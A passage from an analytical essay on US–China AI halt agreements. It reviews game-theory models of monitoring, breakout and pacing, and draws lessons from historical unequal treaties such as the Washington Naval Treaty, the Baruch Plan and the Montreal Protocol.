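An unequal halt may therefore be acceptable to a frightened trailing state but too expensive to monitor. Having the leader pay more of the monitoring costs would barely help. Even if it spent everything it gained from the halt on monitoring, the required share would fall only from 43 to about 40 percent. Cheaper inspections would help more, since they would let the two countries keep an agreement with more unequal terms.

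Gan tests unequal stakes, but changes each country's share of control in a race and under a halt together. If the leader would have 55 percent of control in both cases, the last date the agreement can hold moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60 percent, it moves to month 2.9. The trailing state gains less by avoiding catastrophe when it would control less of the surviving world.

Greater fear of a race can also make an agreement harder to sustain. Gan's own simulation assumes higher risks than the payoff table, with an 80 percent chance that a race ends in catastrophe. At that level, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Safety research during the halt would gradually make a race less deadly, but the threat would become believable only after about six months. In this version, the agreement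 can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

### Compensation and the risk of breakout

Chips offered as compensation would also help the trailing state break out of the halt. Under Gan's model, a trailing state six months behind in AI models but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for at the price Gan uses.

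| Trailing state's research compute, as a share of the leader's | Catch-up time at the start | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 percent (Gan's main example) | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 7 percent | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 18 percent | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 50 percent | 6.0 months | Never |
| 100 percent | 4.4 months | Never |

The main example probably understates what China can do on its own. To make a six-month lead last a year, Gan had to assume that the trailing state's own research was as slow as it would be with only 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. China has about 14 percent of American compute. If its research were as productive per chip as American research, it would fall between the rows for 7 and 18 percent, and the agreement could last only two and a half to eight months. Under the model, today's gap therefore looks less safe for a halt than the headline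 figure of 18.9 months suggests.

Cheaper monitoring again matters more than the exact size of the gap. If monitoring cost half as much, the two countries would need a window of only 3.45 months, so an agreement could start even if they had equal compute. It would last about five months before growth in compute closed the window, unless it also limited that growth.

Sharing research, as Plan A proposes, raises a similar difficulty. If the two countries' models were equally good, any secret advance would put the cheater ahead at once, and no amount of monitoring could give the other country time to respond. Gan avoids this by assuming that a small lead would not win. Two equal countries could sustain the halt until month 12.4 if a cheater needed a lead equal to 12 months of progress, but they could not start the halt if a six-month lead were enough.

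In the model, compensation shortens the catch-up time only if it includes compute that a government could use for a secret program. Annual payments or rented chips would therefore make a halt more valuable to China without bringing a breakout much closer.

### A game about whether to pause

The other study, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), is about a moratorium on superintelligence. It argues against the common view that each state will always do better by racing. Two of its seven coauthors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the Statement on Superintelligence.

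Two states choose once, at the same time, whether to race or to pause. Racing brings a speed advantage but a 15 percent chance of losing control if the racing state wins. Pausing makes development completely safe. Four quantities determine what each state should do:

- The capability gap combines differences in compute, research progress and economic size.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
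- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, covers how far anyone can know what it takes to build superintelligence, and whether it is possible. The higher it is, the less a lead in capability settles who wins.

If W is 1, a safe loss is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C. In the earlier calculation for Plan A, losing control was no worse than losing the race, which corresponds to a C of 0. Roussel and colleagues allow C to exceed 1, so extinction can be much worse than defeat.

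When both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/σ)).

If its rival pauses, a state should pause too when

C ≥ W × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (rival's chance of winning) / 0.15 − 1.

The table applies this formula, and a similar one for a rival that races, to a winner-takes-all contest with σ = 0.1. Each entry in the last three columns is the smallest C at which the state should pause.

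| Leader's chance of winning if both pause | Leader, if its rival pauses | Trailing state, if the leader pauses | Leader, if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73 percent | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 88 percent | Any | 3.6 | 1.4 |

In the middle row, the leader would match a pause if it valued a catastrophe at −0.4, but the trailing state would do so only at −2.8. The trailing state is harder to restrain because it gains more by cutting corners. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance of winning rises from 27 to 62 percent, with a 9 percent risk of catastrophe. The leader could raise its chance only from 73 to 92 percent, with a 14 percent risk of catastrophe.

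The study divides the outcomes into four "worlds". When C is small, both states race. In the middle row, if C is between 2.8 and 4.3, each state will pause if it trusts the other to do so, and otherwise both will race. Above 4.3, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the trailing state does best by pausing too. The fourth world appears when the gap is wide. In the bottom row, with C between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses out of fear while the trailing state races to overtake it. Many American opponents of a pause expect China to behave this way.

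A smaller prize or more uncertainty makes a mutual pause easier. If the prize, W, falls from 1 to 0.7, the trailing state's threshold in the middle row drops from 2.8 to about 1.7. Doubling the uncertainty instead lowers it to 1.2, because neither state can be confident that a sprint would succeed. But there is no way to convert months or chips into the game's capability gap, so the table cannot show where China and the United States stand today.

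Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes since 2023. The polls are mostly of Americans. The November essay in Qiushi is better evidence about Beijing, although it doesn't indicate how large Party leaders think the cost is.

### Signing a halt and keeping it

This game also rules out lock-in by assumption, since each state is as likely to win when both pause as when both race. A pause here means that both continue more slowly and safely until one of them wins. Under an indefinite halt, the trailing state might never get the chance to win.

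Suppose, in the middle row, that a halt eliminated the trailing state's 27 percent chance of winning. If the leader actually stopped, the trailing state would refrain from racing only if C was at least 5.7, twice the original threshold. If the halt halved that chance instead, the threshold would be 4.2.

Deciding whether to sign differs from deciding whether to comply, because without a treaty both countries would usually race. A trailing state with no chance of winning under a halt would still prefer it to a mutual race once C exceeded about 1.5. Between 1.5 and 5.7, it would sincerely want the treaty but would also be tempted to cheat once the leader had stopped. Gan's model shows the same pattern. A share of 8 percent is enough to make a frightened state want the halt, but it takes 43 percent to keep that state honest at an affordable price. In both models, lock-in weakens compliance more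 than it discourages a frightened state from signing.

Roussel and colleagues leave out inspections, which could make a halt workable in that range. They acknowledge other simplifications. The states in their model move only once and cannot respond to each other, they agree about the size of the danger, and they cannot choose a middle course such as pacing. The race also ends as soon as one state has superintelligence.

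### Whether a shared danger restrains anyone

Both studies depend on fear of catastrophe, but Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this fear may have no effect. If a misaligned AI would ruin everyone, a state suffers the same loss whether it or its rival builds the system. A state that expects its rival to go ahead cannot protect itself by waiting, so its decision depends only on the prize for winning, not on the size of the disaster. Tan finds that a larger potential disaster widens the range of conditions in which states deploy AI at an expected loss. Smaller disasters would not stop them either, because the winner would still take nearly everything.

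Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in an earlier study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They found that cooperation becomes more stable when states think the downsides of a hurried race outweigh the advantage of coming first. Tan attributes the difference to timing. Abraham and colleagues consider states that have yet to choose whether to race, while Tan considers a race already under way, in which each state expects the other to speed up. Abraham and colleagues also treat the two countries as identical, so their game cannot show a lead being locked in.

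Tan's argument is convincing for a state deciding alone, if its restraint would not reduce the danger. Under a treaty, the choice is between both countries racing and neither racing, and the danger no longer cancels out of the comparison because it differs between the two outcomes. The argument then supports only a warning about cheating near the end of a race, when a state that doubts its rival's restraint will see little safety in its own. Tan recommends legal liability for unsafe deployment and sharing the prize between winner and loser. Sharing the prize would also reduce what a trailing state would lose under a halt.

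### Letting the trailing state catch up first

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe a form of restraint that would avoid lock-in. They model two competing companies but think the results might apply to the United States and China. Each company chooses its speed from day to day, while safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the companies' top speed. Disaster becomes possible when the best model is more advanced than safety research can handle.

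In the pacing equilibrium, whichever company is behind moves at full speed until it catches up, while the leader slows or stops. Both then advance together at the speed of safety research. This works like a common ceiling, and the trailing side needs no other compensation.

Whether the leader will wait depends on the danger. Suppose a company's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's, and λ summarizes the risk of disaster in a permanent race that starts from a tie at the safety limit. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between these values, either pacing or permanent racing can sustain itself, so the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other.

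Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1. They set λ at 0.9. If the leader waits and its rival keeps racing after drawing level, the leader earns 0.3396, less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing at once. The leader therefore waits only if it expects the rival to slow down after catching up. A leader whose models are already far ahead of safety research may also refuse to wait, because it would lose too much growth while the danger continued.

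Here, as in the calculation for Plan A, the leader is the harder party to persuade. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reaches a similar result for an equal treaty between unequal countries, and adds that the trailing state could offer concessions to an unwilling leader. The lock-in objection calls for the opposite, with the leader compensating the trailing state.

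The leader would also need to see what its rival was building. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies keep new models hidden before releasing them, because a company that cheats can build a longer lead before anyone responds. At intermediate levels of danger, companies can sustain pacing only if this delay before release is short enough. If the American government agreed to wait for China, each government would have good reason to ask for access to unreleased models from the other country's labs.

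## Earlier treaties between unequal states

Several governments have faced the choice these models describe. In 1922 Japan agreed to keep a smaller navy than the United States. In 1946 the Soviet Union refused an American plan to put atomic energy under international control. China rejected one nuclear treaty in 1963 and joined two others in the 1990s. China also agreed to give up useful chemicals that damage the ozone layer, after richer countries promised to pay for the change.

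### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan raced to build capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers that then decided wars at sea. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that they stop. His speech, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), called for at least ten years without new capital ships and for limits that took account of each navy's existing strength, which was close to a freeze in place. Hughes was blunter in a cable to Tokyo, the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, where he described the alternatives as "either competition in production or stopping where we are".

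Japan and the United States disagreed about how far behind the Japanese fleet was. According to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), Japanese delegates put their existing fleet at 70.5 percent of the American one. Hughes also counted unfinished ships, in proportion to the work done on them. By that count the ratio was "nearer 10–5 than 10–6", so he considered an offer of 60 percent generous. Negotiators could have a similar argument over AI chips, because a country's share of installed chips can differ from its share of new ones.

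Japan wanted a fleet 70 percent as large as the American one because its planners thought an attacking fleet had to be at least 50 percent larger than the defending one. With Japan at 70 percent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as the Japanese fleet, too small to attack with confidence. With Japan at 60 percent, it would be 1.67 times as large. The American navy made similar calculations, so both sides believed ten percentage points could decide a war in the western Pacific.

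In the treaty of February 6, 1922 (reprinted in Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922), Japan accepted a long-term limit of 315,000 tons of capital ships, 60 percent of the 525,000 tons allowed to the United States. At 70 percent, Japan could have had another 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

The United States also made a large and visible sacrifice. The Spectator's *The Washington Conference* reported at the time that Hughes offered to scrap 30 American ships totaling 845,740 tons. Half of them were new, and some were already 60 to 80 percent complete. Hughes asked Japan to give up 17 ships of about 449,000 tons. The American ships under construction would have widened the gap, so scrapping them partly protected Japan from falling further behind.

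### Why Japan accepted 60 percent

Japan's chief delegate, the navy minister Kato Tomosaburo, still had to defend the lower ratio at home. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a State Department record from 1936, quotes the minutes of Kato's talks with Hughes. Kato wondered "by what arguments could he justify it to his own people". He suggested that it would help if the United States agreed not to strengthen its bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii.

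In Article XIX of the Washington Naval Treaty, the United States and Britain promised not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands, including Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong. Hawaii was exempt. Japan accepted the same restriction on Formosa (now Taiwan) and several other island groups. Without strong forward bases, the larger American fleet would have found it hard to fight near Japan. In The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, the naval historian John Maurer judges that the exchange gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific, despite its smaller fleet.

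The United States gave up little in the exchange. According to Maurer, Hughes believed that Congress would never pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime. The concession was therefore worth much more to Japan. Kato also won the right to keep the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap. In return, the United States could finish two more ships of its own.

Japan also had good reasons to want an agreement. Its naval budget rose from about 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, almost a third of all government spending. The economy shrank by more than 8 percent in 1921. Kato admitted that Japan could not keep up this pace. President Warren Harding had told a journalist privately that the United States would race if the others refused to settle, and it had the money to win.

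*Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936* (Oh 2025) argues that most Japanese leaders accepted a weaker navy in exchange for recognition as one of the great powers. They also needed foreign loans to build up industry. Kato Kanji, a vice admiral who led the naval opposition, called the American proposal "outrageous", but Kato Tomosaburo had enough authority to overrule officers like him.

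American negotiators also benefited from codebreaking. *Yardley and Yap*, a short history from the US National Security Agency, explains that American codebreakers had learned that Japan would settle for less than its delegates were demanding. Hughes could therefore hold out for 60 percent. A country with much better AI for espionage could gain the same advantage in talks about a halt.

### Japan's withdrawal

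The limits on capital ships lasted until the end of 1936, but the rivalry moved to smaller ships. The treaty restricted the size of cruisers but not their number, so Japan invested in these ships and in better technology. At a conference in London in 1930, Japan accepted limits on them as well. It could have about 70 percent as much tonnage as the United States in these classes overall, but only 60 percent in heavy cruisers.

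Asada (1993) used Japanese naval records in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* to show that opposition had been growing inside the Japanese navy throughout the 1920s. It became public after the London agreement. Oh attributes the change mainly to the economic depression of the early 1930s, which discredited the leaders who had cooperated with the West. In 1934 a Japanese ambassador said instead that his countrymen resented the ratio because a 1924 American law excluded Japanese immigrants. President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed this as a smoke screen. Oh's point about timing is persuasive, because Japan stayed in the naval system for years after that law passed.

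Japan gave notice on December 29, 1934, the date of Hull's *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*, two days before the deadline for giving notice if the treaty was to end in 1936. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, the ambassador explained that his government wanted to abolish the ratio system.

Japan proposed replacing the ratio with a common ceiling, preferably low enough that even Japan would have to scrap ships. The chief American delegate, Davis, rejected this on January 15, 1936, in a statement recorded in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*. "Equal armaments do not insure equal security," he said, because some countries have longer coastlines to defend, more distant possessions or better natural protection. The United States offered to cut all fleets in proportion, which would have kept the ratio. Japan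 left the conference that day.

A common ceiling would have removed Japan's grievance, but the leading power would not accept one. American officials might also reject a common ceiling on AI chips, arguing that the United States has allies to protect and more networks to defend.

Article XIX, Japan's main compensation, lapsed with the treaty. When Britain suggested renewing it separately in 1936, American officials refused because Japan no longer gave anything in return. But bases take years to build, and Congress had still not funded strong defenses on Guam when Japan captured the island in December 1941. A limit on bases can therefore keep benefiting the other side after the agreement ends.

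The treaty is the clearest evidence that a trailing state can accept second place. But Japan accepted it for a fixed period, at 60 percent of the American level and with a local advantage. China has about 14 percent of American compute, so a halt that left chips where they are would require a much larger concession. Plan A would give the United States a 35 percent share and China 20 percent, or 57 percent of the American level, which is close to Japan's ratio.

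Geography also helped Japan in a way it can't help China in AI. A fleet loses strength as it sails away from its bases, so 60 percent could be enough near home, but an AI model works as well in Shanghai as in San Francisco. The naval treaty also saved Japan money and left its civilian economy alone, whereas chip limits would affect Chinese factories and hospitals as well as the armed forces.

### The Baruch Plan

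The gap was wider in 1946, when the United States had about nine atomic bombs and no other country had any. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb's development, reports that two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had predicted during the war that the lead would last no more than three or four years. They wanted an international agreement before the lead disappeared.

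On June 14, 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations. Under *The Baruch Plan* (1946), an International Atomic Development Authority would control uranium and thorium supplies, run every plant that could make material for bombs, and have the sole right to study atomic explosives. Countries would let its inspectors in, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation.

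Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the system of control was working and the penalties were in place. It would also hand over its technical knowledge in stages. The earlier American report on which the plan drew, excerpted by the Nuclear Museum, said explicitly that the United States need not stop making bombs when the plan began.

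Baruch left the exact stages to be negotiated. The table shows roughly what each country would have had if the plan had collapsed partway through.

| When the plan collapses | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| After the survey of uranium | Bombs, plants and know-how | No bomb, and foreigners know where its uranium is |
| After the authority takes over all dangerous plants | Bombs and know-how | No bomb, but perhaps a plant on its territory that it could seize |
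| After the United States disposes of its bombs | Know-how and experienced engineers | Shared know-how, and perhaps a plant |

Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have taken most of its risk before receiving most of its reward. The last row would have been an improvement for the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted to spread the authority's plants around the world, and estimated that a country that seized one could build a bomb within 12 months, compared with several years if it started from nothing. The plan would therefore have shortened the time needed for a breakout, as extra chips would in Gan's model.

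The rule against vetoes added to the Soviet disadvantage. Ten of the 12 members of the UN commission that discussed the plan voted for a report that included it, and the other two, the Soviet Union and Poland, abstained. A Soviet official could expect a similar majority in any body that judged violations. MIRI's two-country council would protect China from this problem.

### The Soviet refusal

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with disarmament first. Smith (1946), in a telegram from the American embassy in Moscow, quotes the Soviet press account of an agreement that would ban atomic weapons and "provide for destruction of existing stores". Only the United States had any stores, so Gromyko's plan would have required it to give up its advantage before it could be sure that nobody else was building a bomb. Baruch's plan had a similar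 problem for the Soviet Union, which would have had to accept inspections while the United States stayed armed.

In October 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly condemned Baruch's plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Soviet records discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Joseph Stalin personally approved changes to the Soviet position. One of his government's scientific advisers had warned that the position looked weak because it seemed to oppose any inspection, and Stalin agreed to call for permanent international control. The order of steps remained a problem, and in 1948 Soviet diplomats still insisted that production quotas were useless without an accompanying ban on atomic weapons.

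Better terms might not have changed the outcome. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin ordered a crash program to build a bomb. Gromyko said decades later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew that President Truman would not give up the American ones. According to the Wilson Center's account, Stalin's close attention to the talks doesn't prove that he wanted an agreement. So the case shows that a trailing state can reject terms that leave the leader armed, but not that fairer terms would have succeeded.

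The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, a little over three years after Baruch's speech. In its early stages, the plan would have preserved an American monopoly that was about to end anyway, and a state that close to building its own bomb gives up a lot by waiting.

The bomb made the Soviet Union safer from American attack. The comparison with AI fails if Scher is right that a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builders too, because building one would not make China safer. If Chinese leaders disagree with Scher, they will see superintelligence much as Stalin saw the bomb.

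Catching up was also easier to define in 1949. A country with a few bombs could do terrible damage to a country with hundreds, so the first Soviet test changed the relationship at once. A Chinese model that matched today's best American one would not have the same effect if American labs released a better model a few months later.

### China and the 1963 test ban

On August 5, 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States then had about 28,000 nuclear warheads. Like the Soviet Union in 1946, China had none, but it was close to its first test.

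The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty still allowed underground tests, with which the United States and the Soviet Union already had experience. A new nuclear state would find it easier to test its first device in the open air, and the treaty offered China nothing in return for giving up that option. The push for a test ban had already hurt China before the treaty was signed. In 1959 the Soviet Union went back on a promise to supply China with a sample bomb, giving its test-ban talks with the West as a reason.

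The Chinese government denounced the treaty as a fraud that protected the three powers' monopoly, and instead proposed a world conference on destroying all nuclear weapons. Like Gromyko's plan, its proposal would have required the leading states to disarm and the trailing state to give up only weapons it had not yet built.

Chinese suspicions had some basis. American officials hoped a test ban would hold China back. That July, President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev about joint action against the Chinese program, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. China tested an atomic bomb on October 16, 1964, and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967. It continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

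The 1963 treaty also did little to restrict the leading country. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing it, because the treaty still allowed tests underground. Signatories that were already testing could continue, while newcomers found it harder to start.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is openly unequal. Only countries that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, count as nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear programs. The recognized nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline.

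China beat the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's deadline for recognition as a nuclear state by 26 months. It still stayed out for more than two decades and criticized the treaty as discriminatory, then joined in March 1992. By then it was politically isolated after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and France, the other recognized nuclear state outside the treaty, had announced that it would join.

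Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty confirmed China's status as one of five legitimate nuclear powers. India, which had tested a device in 1974, could join only by giving up the option of nuclear weapons, and refused. China had once accused other states of shutting it out, but it now benefited from the same kind of exclusion. This suggests that China objected less to unequal treaties in general than to being disadvantaged by one.

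An AI agreement could also offer China status in return for joining, for example through a seat on MIRI's two-country council. But China already had the bomb when it joined the NPT, while the council seat would confirm its status before it had models or chips equal to America's, so the recognition would be less complete.

### The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is the closest precedent for China accepting a freeze while behind. It bans all nuclear explosions, so no country that honors it can add to its test record. The United States had carried out 1,030 tests and the Soviet Union 715, but China had carried out only 45. China therefore accepted a permanent ratio of 23 American tests to each of its own. China and the United States both signed on September 24, the first day they could.

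China had prepared carefully by continuing to test nuclear weapons after the United States, Russia and Britain had stopped. The United States held its last test in September 1992, and China carried out seven more between October 1993 and July 1996. One came in May 1995, four days after NPT members extended that treaty indefinitely. The tests helped China develop smaller, more modern warheads, and it announced a moratorium only when the series was complete.

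In the 1990s China trailed the leading nuclear states and used the delay before the nuclear test ban to keep testing. The leaders let it because a few more Chinese tests did little to threaten them. A rush of training runs before a halt on AI would instead favor the leader.

China also won concessions in the negotiations. It dropped its request for an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions in return for a possible review after ten years. It wanted inspections to be hard to start, and the final text requires at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council to approve one.

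China probably cared less about the number of tests than about whether its weapons worked. It then had a few hundred warheads, compared with about 11,000 for the United States, but believed that a small force able to survive an attack would deter one. Nobody knows whether a country could likewise have enough AI without matching its rival, since better models and more chips bring continuing gains in business and research as well as war.

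Neither China nor the United States ratified the treaty, and it did not limit the number of warheads. China had accepted inferiority in testing, which it no longer needed, but remained free to add warheads, and it has since built up its force. Maurer cites an estimate of about 300 new missile silos and argues that talks with Beijing have little prospect of success until China's arsenal matches the American one. In July 2020 Fu Cong, the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, said China would gladly join nuclear talks if the United States first came down to China's level. Japan had asked for much the same in 1936.

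### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Americans used more than a kilogram of CFCs per person each year, while people in China used only a few hundredths of a kilogram.

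The original Montreal Protocol let developing countries increase their use of CFCs while developed countries cut theirs. Developed countries were to halve their use by the end of the 1990s, but Article 5 let developing countries delay by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year. China had about 1.1 billion people, so it could have increased its use to almost 330,000 metric tons a year, roughly what the United States used in 1986, and still qualified.

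China still did not join. Its households were beginning to buy refrigerators in large numbers, and the substitutes for CFCs were expensive and mostly owned by Western companies. At the parties' first meeting, in Helsinki in May 1989, China proposed an international fund to cover developing countries' costs. China and India also wanted access to the technology for the substitutes. They had considerable leverage, because growth in their CFC use could have canceled much of the reduction elsewhere.

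The United States at first opposed a new fund but dropped its opposition in June 1990, shortly before the parties met in London. The London Amendment required a complete end to CFCs and created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the agreed extra costs to developing countries of following the treaty, such as the difference in cost between a factory that uses CFCs and one that uses a substitute. The fund began with $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more promised if other large developing countries, above all China and India, joined. China joined on June 14, 1991, and India a year later.

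The amendment also protected developing countries if promised aid did not arrive. It states that their ability to comply will depend on the money and technology they receive. A country that doesn't receive enough can notify the other members, who must then decide what to do, and it faces no penalty procedure in the meantime. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund. An AI agreement could similarly tie a country's duties to the aid it receives, which might ease Chinese fears that Washington would cut off promised chips.

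Members of the Montreal Protocol could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed out, so China had both a reward for joining and a penalty for refusing. Developed countries also moved first, ending CFC production for most uses by 1996, 14 years before the deadline for developing countries.

### China's compliance and the limits of the comparison

China became the world's largest producer of CFCs during the extra time the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries to phase them out. In 1999 it agreed to close its CFC factories in stages in return for $150 million from the protocol's Multilateral Fund, and it ended almost all production in July 2007, two and a half years early.

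The one serious breach of the Montreal Protocol came between 2013 and 2017, when factories in eastern China released large amounts of CFC-11, a banned gas used in foam. Scientists detected the gas at measuring stations in South Korea and Japan, and traced 40 to 60 percent of the increase in global emissions to the region. Emissions fell sharply after the findings became public and the Chinese authorities took action. The breach shows why an agreement needs a way to detect violations without relying on the host country, though it doesn't mean the government planned to cheat. Secret AI training leaves no trace comparable to CFCs in air that anyone can sample, but large data centers use a lot of power and are hard to hide.

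The comparison with AI fails mainly because the ozone treaty did not concern relative military power. No government feared that a rival with more CFCs could defeat or coerce it. China wanted refrigerators, which work just as well with a different gas. Accountants could calculate the cost of switching, and the fund could pay it. If a halt left China weaker than the United States for decades, nobody could calculate how much money would make up for that, and Chinese leaders might refuse any amount.

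The protocol is a better guide to the civilian part of a halt. If limits on AI made Chinese hospitals or factories less productive, a fund could in principle cover some of the loss, but the sums would be far larger. The first offer was up to $240 million, which is less than 1 percent of what Jefferies expects the November chip rules to cost Nvidia in one year.

### What separates the cases

The table compares the six decisions in these four histories. "Alone" means without the leader's consent or help under a treaty.

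| Agreement | Could the trailing state catch up alone? | What it received | What the leader gave up | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Not at a cost it could bear | Position: limits on American bases | 30 ships, half of them new | Japan signed, then gave notice after nearly 13 years |
| Baruch Plan | Yes, in about three years | A promise of know-how, after controls | Its bombs, but last | The Soviet Union refused |
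| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Yes, it tested a bomb 14 months later | Nothing | Tests above ground | China refused |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | It already had the bomb | Position: recognized nuclear status | Nothing new | China joined |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | Not in number of tests, but it needed fewer | Time for a last series, and limits on inspections | Further tests | China signed but did not ratify |
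| Montreal Protocol | Yes, it could build CFC factories | Money, time and technology | Its own CFCs, 14 years earlier | China joined |

Whether the weaker state could expect to catch up on its own explains much of the pattern. The Soviet Union and China refused treaties when they were close to getting a weapon that would change their position. Japan accepted one when it could no longer afford the race, and China signed the comprehensive test ban once it had the warheads it wanted. The ozone treaty is an exception, but China had no reason to want more CFCs than other countries had.

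China's position in AI resembles more than one of these cases. Its models are six to nine months behind America's, which puts it closer to a breakthrough than Stalin was in 1946. In chips, it looks more like Japan in 1921, facing a richer rival whose lead is growing. A treaty that froze models at their current level would be badly timed for China. One that slowed the growth of American compute could appeal to China's leaders if they doubted Huawei's prospects and admitted that doubt to themselves, as Kato did about Japan's budget.

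The kind of compensation also mattered. Where military rank was at stake, the trailing state accepted a local advantage or recognized status in return. Only the ozone treaty relied on money. No great power in these cases gave up its military standing for money. The sample is small, but it gives little support to the idea that annual payments alone could compensate China for a permanent disadvantage in AI.

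The effect of the leader's own sacrifice is harder to separate from the other factors. Trailing states agreed when Hughes offered to scrap American ships on the first day of the Washington Naval Conference, and when developed countries gave up CFCs first. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, which let the United States keep its bombs until the last stage, and China rejected the 1963 test ban treaty, which let the leaders continue testing underground. But China later joined the NPT even though the recognized nuclear states gave up nothing new, so a sacrifice by the leader was not always necessary. It seems to have mattered most when the trailing state had not yet reached the position it wanted.
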